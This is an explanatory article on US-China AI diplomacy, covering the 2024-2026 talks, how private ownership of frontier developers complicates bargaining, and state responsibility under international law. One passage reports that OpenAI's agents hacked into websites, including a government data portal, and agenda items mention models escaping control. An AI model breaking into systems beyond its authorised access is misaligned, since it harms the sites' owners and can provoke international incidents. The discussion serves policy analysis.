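# Private AI developers and arms control talks between governments

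## What are stability talks, and who now builds the technology they discuss?

Stability talks are official discussions in which rival governments try to lower the risk of war, accident or an uncontrolled arms race. The name comes from strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Arms control is a narrower term for agreed limits, such as how many missiles each side may keep or where it may test them. Talks can improve stability without producing arms control, for example by setting up a phone line between two defence ministries that may stop a radar fault from leading to war.

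Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Track 2 talks are between private experts, who can propose ideas that no government has to defend.

The United States and China have tried more than one of these tracks on nuclear weapons. Official talks resumed briefly and then stalled, and a senior US official publicly complained about China's responsiveness, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Scholars and retired officials from the United States also met Chinese academics in exchanges that the press called semi-official, though they were closer to Track 2. In both kinds of talks, it was clear that the governments owned the weapons, so a government that offered to limit its arsenal was offering to limit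 its own property. The US government had 1,770 deployed warheads, and the Pentagon estimated that the Chinese government had about 500 operational ones. Private contractors build missiles and submarines for the US military, but no contractor keeps a warhead of its own or sells access to one.

### The companies and their money

Private companies known as frontier developers train and own the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major US players. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, whose model startled Silicon Valley in early 2025, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

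Private investors pay for much of this work. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the paper that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion and leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A valuation indicates how much a company can raise by selling shares, not how much it has to spend. Sheehan argued that Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips.

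Beijing steers its companies more openly than Washington does. The Los Angeles Times described a state-sanctioned Chinese strategy of fitting AI into particular industries, while US companies race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined threshold at which a model could do any intellectual task that a person can. US specialists disagree about whether Chinese leaders care less about AGI. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Joe Biden, thinks they do. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department in the same years, doubts it, and points out that the heads of top Chinese labs complain openly about how little computing power they have. The disagreement matters in negotiations because, if only US companies are trying to build the most dangerous systems, China can argue that stopping them is the United States' job.

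### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. One round followed, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

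The talks went badly, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They said the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated that as an academic worry and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Sullivan's explanation was that Chinese officials see a trap in any US proposal to restrict a capability. A Chinese chronology in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) mentions only "in-depth discussions" of AI risks and global governance. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but Remler, the only participant the newspaper names, is American.

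Biden and Xi reached the first substantive agreement that November in Lima, Peru. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. This statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, though people often describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. A government could keep the commitment while using AI to read its early-warning radar or plan targets, as long as a person made the final decision. The leaders also called for prudence in military AI generally but gave no detail.

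Sullivan told the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. The second round the two governments had planned never took place. Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, where, according to Fudan University, AI appeared only as a promising area for cooperation.

### Beijing, May 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over it had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Fudan article, the agenda under consideration had three items: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave in unintended ways, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source frontier models,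 which anyone can download and run.

Responsibility for AI had also moved from the diplomats and science officials who ran the Geneva round to trade negotiators on both sides, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the likely US lead. The Fudan authors saw this as practical because the trade teams met often and had the steadiest channel available. They also expected the change to pull the AI talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

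Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) explains that in US usage the phrase often implies risk reduction between rivals. China used the same phrase, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi tied it to respect for China's political system and its "core interests", and Taiwan is central to those. The nuclear strategist's definition at the head of this section therefore covers only part of what Chinese officials mean by strategic stability.

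The clearest statement on AI itself came from China's Foreign Ministry. A spokesperson said on May 19 that the Chinese and U.S. presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The dialogue opened in New York on September 20 as part of a round of trade consultations. Bessent led the US delegation, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, covers trade and mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. China's Commerce Ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation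 mechanism", as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

Bessent reported much more. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline. He also said they wanted a common view of dangers such as runaway agents (AI programs that act on their own and escape their operators' control) and would meet again in Shenzhen in November.

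Xi was in Washington for a summit within the week, and the talks took their present form there. The governments agreed to hold a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November, and to set up an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

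The two governments published separate accounts, which nearly match on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue" and used only the term "AI". The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said both leaders had agreed to use that name.

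Neither government explained what counts as an incident or what one side must tell the other, and these omissions matter more than the vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026) pointed them out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the morning after the White House released its fact sheet. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system and a market crash would each require different people on the call. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

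### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent set out the US aims for the next stage. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

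Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced US chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Chinese readout of the meeting mentioned neither. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* summarises the readout's passage on AI as a call for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The same article says the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other of incidents. This is much weaker than the September wording, in which both governments said they had agreed to establish one.

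A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a looser version, that no *major* military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. The first would cover a drone's choice of target or a ship's automatic defence against a missile, while the second might cover little beyond the order to begin a campaign.

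The Chinese account confirms neither version. In the Xinhua wording, which Rediff (2026) prints beside Bessent's, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording doesn't mention armed forces, and it describes a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the two men. Xi may well have agreed to more at the meeting, but it is hard to hold one government to a promise that only the other has described in public. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how the promise would work or how it would be monitored. The Lima sentence of 2024 is narrow, but for now it remains the firmer commitment because both governments published it.

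Trump added on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). During the same trip, Trump and Xi met with Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks.

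Working-level talks continue under the trade mechanism. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed November 27 for the next AI dialogue, with He and Bessent designated to lead it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of late November, the record consists of statements about human control, an incident channel with no published rules, and a dialogue whose agenda is not yet settled.

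In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the next item on that agenda be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods has a similar focus. A president can order his generals to keep a person in charge of a weapon, but testing a model before release depends on the company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that holds the model and decides when to release it.

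The incident channel has the same difficulty. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by the Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche finds it unclear how Washington would have assured Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way if the agents had reached sensitive Chinese infrastructure instead. US officials would have been answering for software they had not built or launched, and they might have known little more about it than the company had told them.

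Executives have travelled with Trump to the summits, but no frontier developer is a party to anything the two governments have agreed. How can a government make and keep a promise about companies it does not own, and show its rival that it has kept it?

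## Why does private ownership make bargaining between governments harder?

Nuclear arms control is an imperfect guide to AI diplomacy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, gives five reasons in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026):

- **Verification.** Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but they can't count algorithms or discover everything a given algorithm can do.
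- **Dual use.** A fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, while the same AI model can speed up research and help someone to kill.
- **Sources of danger.** Arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened each other. AI also brings dangers from terrorists and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend.
- **Private competition.** In the United States at least, private companies drive the work, and many of them compete with each other.
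- **Uncertainty.** Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, whereas governments basically knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

Sullivan concludes that the role of private companies means more people must take part in the discussions. Competition between the companies makes this harder than it sounds. If a country had a single developer, its government could bring the chief executive into the delegation and settle the matter. With several competing developers, each can object to the terms and has reason to worry that the others will cheat.

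### Knowledge and incentives

A government negotiating over its own warheads knows how many it has, but it depends on companies for the equivalent knowledge about AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that knowledge of the models' strengths and weaknesses is held mostly by the companies that build them. He warns that a sudden advance could catch officials unprepared. Sullivan was already worried about this when he left office. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he pointed out that AI is developed outside government and its system of security clearances.

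A poorly informed delegation might offer to ban a capability that one of its own companies already has, and so break the promise on the day it signs, or it might resist a limit it could have accepted without giving anything up, because no company was close to reaching it. A US executive order of June 2026 should help. According to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, the order requires US companies to give the federal government access to their newest models before public release. It would still not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in-house.

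Better information would not be enough, because the companies have their own aims. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it can't fully observe. Here the government is the principal and the developer is the agent, though the relationship is unusual because the US government, for example, did not hire OpenAI to carry out its foreign policy. *How technology is reshaping the world order* (Bradford, 2026) states that technology companies seek to maximise profits for their shareholders. Governments still need these companies for economic growth and national security, which in Bradford's view explains why governments hesitate to restrain them.

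*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, relays reports that Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public, has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. The article argues that such commitments, together with quarterly reporting to shareholders, give the company a powerful incentive against any pause. The incentive is real but perhaps weaker than it appears, since Anthropic could stop training new models and use the same data centres to serve its existing ones.

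A company may want more restraint than its government does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, and Trump rejected the idea. Fried reports that Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, told an audience at the Vatican that developers alone cannot set the ethical boundaries of their systems, because competitive and financial incentives shape the technology. A company facing those incentives might welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone but refuse to slow down alone if it expected its competitors to continue.

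### Consent at home, doubt abroad

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gives the standard account of how domestic interests affect international negotiations. In this account, a national leader negotiates at two tables, with foreign counterparts at the international table (Level I) and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at the domestic table (Level II). Each side's win-set is the set of possible international agreements that would gain enough support at home. The two governments can agree only on something in both win-sets.

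Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that is necessary to endorse an agreement or carry it out. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and labour unions withhold the cooperation it needs, ratification has failed, even if parliament approves the programme. Similarly, AI developers have no vote in the Senate, but an agreement that depends on their test results will fail if they contest every request for those results.

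Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many months a developer must wait between finishing a model and releasing it. China insists on at least three months, and US companies will tolerate at most six, so the two governments can settle anywhere between three and six. If the companies would tolerate only four, the US delegation could negotiate a shorter delay, because it could truthfully say that the companies would reject anything longer. If the companies would tolerate only two, the governments could not reach a deal.

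Negotiators use this kind of weakness deliberately. Putnam recounts that during the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. US officials could cite their AI companies in the same way. Chinese officials would find this harder, since Segal and many other Western analysts think the Chinese Communist Party controls the country's technology firms, even if their interests do not always coincide.

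Domestic interests can also help a negotiation. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, and Jimmy Carter agreed to lift controls on US oil prices. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other governments were asking for, and the summit helped that minority win. Developers that would slow down if their rivals did could similarly help governments reach an AI agreement. A domestic rule would help these developers less because it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

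Even a government that has won consent at home must convince the other side that it can deliver. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise for its own gain, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep the promise but lacks the support at home. Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. In the mid-1980s, West German officials held back from economic coordination partly because they feared that the Reagan administration, however sincere its promises, would be politically unable to cut its budget deficit.

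Deliberate and involuntary defection can be hard to tell apart, and a government may pass one off as the other. Private developers make this deception easier. If a US company exceeded an agreed limit, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the US government had failed to stop it, had chosen not to look, or had quietly encouraged it. They would probably not assume good faith. Sullivan recalls that even the sentence agreed in Lima, which required nothing from any company, took more than a year to negotiate.

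A government might tie its developers more closely to the state to reassure a rival that it can control them. But this would also give the rival more reason to treat the developers' products as weapons. Bego (2026), writing for Chatham House, warns that deep integration between the technology industry and the military could increase distrust between countries.

### An illustration: five companies, then ten

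Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of companies matters. The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that an agreement requires every developer in a country to follow a rule for one year, and that each has a 0.95 probability of complying. Suppose also that failures are independent, so that a breach by one company makes a breach by another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all of them comply is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each company:

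- five companies: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77
- ten companies: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A government with ten companies that are each 95 percent reliable has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one breach within the year. To raise the chance of full compliance to 95 percent, each company would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

The calculation treats a single breach as a failure of the whole agreement. This is too strict for a late report, but about right if a company publishes a dangerous open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), because nobody can recall the copies.

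It is less realistic to assume that companies comply independently of one another when one regulator oversees them all. If a strong regulator works properly with probability 0.95, and every company complies when it works and cheats when it fails, the chance of full compliance is 0.95, whether the country has five companies or fifty. The rival government has only one institution to assess, which should make the promise of compliance easier to believe, but the whole industry would cheat if that institution failed.

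Commercial pressure can also make companies fail together. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm, and in those years each company complies with probability 0.99. In the tenth year, a competitor's breakthrough sets off a race, and the probability falls to 0.59. Averaged over both kinds of year, each company still complies with probability 0.95, and the chance that all ten comply is 0.81, compared with 0.60 if their failures were independent. In a race year, however, about four of the ten would break the rule, and the chance that all ten comply would be about one in 200. The agreement is supposed to prevent races, so a rival government would have good reason to care more about race years than about the average.

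### Do technology firms rival states?

These difficulties would matter much less if a government could tell its companies what to do. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks states have lost some of that power. *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021) called the world "technopolar", meaning that big technology companies are increasingly geopolitical actors themselves. His best-known example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* recounts that Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian naval assets, and that even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

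Realists, who regard states as the main actors in world politics, think that this exaggerates the companies' position. Walt (2021), in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, replied that corporations operate under rules that governments make and enforce. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, suddenly could not get chips because a government had blocked the sales. Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, added that US chip controls went ahead although they harmed Apple and Intel. He also quoted a TikTok insider who said that the Chinese government would rather see the company die than let it be sold to Americans. Drezner thinks it is easy to underestimate how much capital depends on the state.

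The two camps disagree less about China than about the United States. Bremmer himself describes Chinese technology firms as serving the Communist Party's goals. By 2025 he was writing about state and corporate power fusing in the United States, rather than the companies winning. The difficulties of private ownership therefore mostly, though not only, affect what the US government can promise.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the argument in 2026. Anthropic had barred the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and it refused when the Pentagon asked to use them for any lawful military purpose. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026)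 treated the dispute as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that companies now had to fear partial nationalisation or ruin if they made a wrong step.

The government went further in June. Three days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Fried, the government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give officials early access to future models.

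The June order is strong evidence for the realists, since few states could do anything comparable to another state. The Pentagon dispute is more ambiguous. Anthropic kept its restrictions, lost military contracts and sued, and the courts have so far given conflicting rulings. US officials evidently found it easier to stop the company from doing something than to make it do something. This matters for arms control because a government can keep a promise to block a release by issuing an order, but it needs help from the people who built a model to keep a promise to explain how the model works or to report an accident quickly.

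Some people want the state to own all or part of the AI companies, not just give them orders. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left in private hands. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. Trump said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel, which gave it about 9.9 percent of the shares but no board seat. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both outright ownership and softer forms of control, such as equity stakes and profit sharing, because he thinks political decisions would replace competition.

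A stake like that would do little for arms control, because it would not let officials direct the company and would give the government a financial reason to dislike a slowdown. Full nationalisation would give officials much more control, but Segal expects that an overbearing government would slow innovation and make foreign customers mistrust US technology. Chinese officials can foresee these drawbacks too, so they may doubt that the US government would use its most drastic powers merely to keep a promise to them.

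### Private contractors built nuclear weapons too

Private industry has been part of arms control from the beginning. Contractors helped build nuclear arsenals, profited from them and lobbied for more orders, yet governments still negotiated limits. Private profit alone therefore doesn't prevent an agreement. AI differs in who owns the product, who pays for it and who decides when to use it.

Unlike a warhead contractor, a frontier developer keeps what it builds and lets the government use it under a contract. A warhead contractor also has only one lawful customer, so production ends when that customer stops ordering. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The years differ and the government figure leaves out defence, but the gap suggests that the government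 can't halt the work by withdrawing its money. Months after losing its place in new Pentagon contracts, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams cites.

A rival government may care most about who decides how AI is used. A missile contractor can't launch missiles, but an AI developer runs its own models every day and decides when to release them and which customers can have them. Fried explains that the Pentagon saw a danger in this, because a supplier that can suspend its service in a crisis has authority that traditionally belongs to elected leaders and military commanders. Chinese negotiators have a related problem, because some of the decisions they most want to influence belong to executives who have made no commitments to them.

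A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposes holding countries responsible for what their companies do. A government could then hold its rival to account even for a decision that a company made on its own.

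## How does international law let a state answer for its companies?

A government is not normally responsible to other governments for what private companies do. If a US developer's software damages a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital may be able to sue the developer, but China has no automatic claim against the United States. Holding countries responsible for everything their companies do, as the Bulletin article proposed, would require changing the law.

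China could not take the developer to an international court either, because international law places most of its duties on states. Human rights law, for example, does not oblige private companies to take precautions against an AI catastrophe, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on whether states must regulate AI. A foreign government has to make its claim against the company's home state. It can argue that the company's conduct counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, or that the state failed in a duty to control the company.

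### When a company's act becomes the state's

The usual starting point is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do because they believe they are obliged to. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Articles 5, 8 and 11 matter most for AI developers.

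Article 5 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) covers a company that domestic law has empowered "to exercise elements of the governmental authority". The commentary gives the examples of private firms that guard prisons and airlines that help with immigration control. If a US statute let OpenAI decide, on the government's behalf, which foreigners could use a dangerous model, those decisions might count as acts of the United States. Training a model and selling access to it would not count, even under close regulation, because both are ordinary business activities.

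Article 8 covers a company acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. The rule is easy to apply when the state gave instructions. If a military command hires a developer to break into a foreign network, the state is responsible for the break-in, and possibly for unplanned steps incidental to the mission.

Control is much harder to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets. The judges held that this was not enough, and that Nicaragua needed to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The United States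 was still responsible for its own officials' actions, including arming the contras and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

In 1999, appeal judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The ICJ declined to follow them in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, so a government before the ICJ would most likely still face the effective control test.

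By that standard, neither subsidies nor Pentagon contracts would turn a developer's conduct into US conduct. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off its foreign users was an act of the United States, but the power to give such an order does not amount to control over a particular test or release. Under the Commission's commentary, state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state either. A US official who believes that the Communist Party controls every Chinese lab would still need evidence that Chinese officials had directed the conduct in question.

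Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct if it later "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it did attribute the continuing occupation, because Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to keep the hostages. Similarly, if a company's agents entered a foreign network by accident and a government's intelligence service then kept using the network, that government would have great difficulty disowning the intrusion. Only confirming that the intrusion happened would not be enough under Article 11, which requires a state to adopt the conduct as well as acknowledge it.

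### The duty to control private actors

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop people under its jurisdiction from harming other states. A state that breaches this duty answers for its own failure, so nobody has to prove that it controlled the private actor. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) argues that attribution is much simpler in these cases than governments seem to realise.

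The duty has applied to private arms makers since at least the 19th century. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. Britain was neutral and had not ordered the ship, but it acted on warnings too late to stop it. In 1872 arbitrators required Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders.

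The best-known modern statement of this obligation comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the ICJ said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) explains that a state is responsible only if it knew of the danger and had a real possibility of preventing or reducing the harm. A danger's origin in a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it.

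This is a duty of conduct, which requires effort, rather than a duty of result, which requires a particular outcome. Ridings, who leads the Commission's current work on the subject, describes it in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) as a duty to use adequate means and "to do the utmost".

The difference is large when a government has many companies to supervise. Under a duty of result, the government with ten developers in the earlier illustration would break its promise as soon as one of them broke the rule. Under a duty of conduct, it would keep its promise by passing a sensible law and enforcing it, even if a developer broke the rule. A government would find a duty of conduct easier to accept, but its rival would get less from it.

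The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result can blur. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, observes that once a rule specifies the conduct it requires, performing that conduct becomes the result. If an AI treaty obliged governments to inspect every large data centre once a year, each side could judge compliance by whether the inspections had taken place.

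The ICJ made the duty more demanding in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, calling the standard "stringent". It said that a state may be responsible for failing to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. According to Ridings, the court expected states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government that left dangerous development unregulated could be in breach even if it had built nothing itself.

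That is far from certain, because environmental law has treaties and decades of scientific assessment behind it, and AI has little of either. Oyarzábal, who sits on the Commission with Ridings, warns against treating environmental rules as a template for everything else. Ridings herself notes that the judges did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

### Space companies and weapons smugglers

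A treaty can avoid much of this uncertainty by specifying a state's responsibility for its private actors. The strongest model is Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Soviet Union had wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. The compromise allowed companies but made their home states responsible for what they did there.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, "whether such activities are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state, as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds*. A foreign government therefore doesn't have to prove that the home state instructed the company or had effective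 control over it. A commentary from the International Institute of Space Law argues that the home state is responsible for a private operator's wrongful act whatever its national space law contains, so it can't plead that its statutes were too weak.

China has already used this clause against the United States over a private company, SpaceX. In December 2021 it complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and reminded other states of Article VI. The United States disputed that there had been a serious risk of collision, but it could not disclaim responsibility on the grounds that SpaceX is privately owned.

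A treaty that makes a state responsible for its companies does not automatically give its officials legal power over them. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that US regulators may not block a private space venture on the basis of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. If she is right, the United States could have a duty to other countries to supervise ventures that its agencies have no authority under domestic law to supervise.

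Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, addresses the danger that terrorists and smugglers might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons. They must also secure and account for sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state, including those that took no part in negotiating it.

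Passing the law is a duty of result, since anyone can check whether a country has done it. The requirement that the law be effective is closer to a duty of conduct, so a state is not in breach just because a smuggler escapes the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges its members to legislate for people and companies under their jurisdiction.

An AI agreement could borrow from either text, but neither fits perfectly. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority, which describes a smuggler better than a licensed AI developer. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would cover the licensed developer, and a rival government would probably prefer it for that reason. But Article VI was written when almost no private companies operated in space. Accepting the same responsibility for an AI industry that runs millions of tasks an hour would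 be a much larger commitment, and either government might reasonably refuse.

### Treaties and political promises

The United States and China have not accepted anything like these clauses for AI. Their statements so far look like political commitments, which either side can break without violating international law.

Whether a text is legally binding depends on what its authors intended, not on its title. In 2026 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted draft conclusions to help governments tell binding texts from non-binding ones. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) reproduces them. An express statement that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that it isn't. Without such a statement, lawyers have to look at the evidence as a whole, and the lack of a statement does not by itself make the text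 binding.

The separate US and Chinese statements offer little evidence that either government intended to be bound. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen promise about military decisions may not even meet the Commission's definition of a *non-binding* agreement, which covers only written agreements.

A government can occasionally bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the ICJ held that French leaders had legally committed France to end its atmospheric nuclear tests, because they had said so publicly and meant to be bound. Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" is much too vague to bind the United States this way.

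If the United States broke a treaty on AI, China could demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may use, within limits, to make another state comply. If the United States broke a political promise, China could still protest or cancel the next round of talks, since neither requires a legal breach. The practical difference between a treaty and a political promise may therefore be smaller than it sounds.

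Political promises also suit a technology that changes every few months, because governments can agree on them quickly and revise them without finding 67 votes in the Senate. Such promises can also refer to existing law, as Ma Xinmin, the Commission's Chinese member, pointed out. A joint statement that due diligence applies to AI agents would create no new duty, but would make it harder for either government to deny the existing duty later.

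### Does due diligence bind states in cyberspace?

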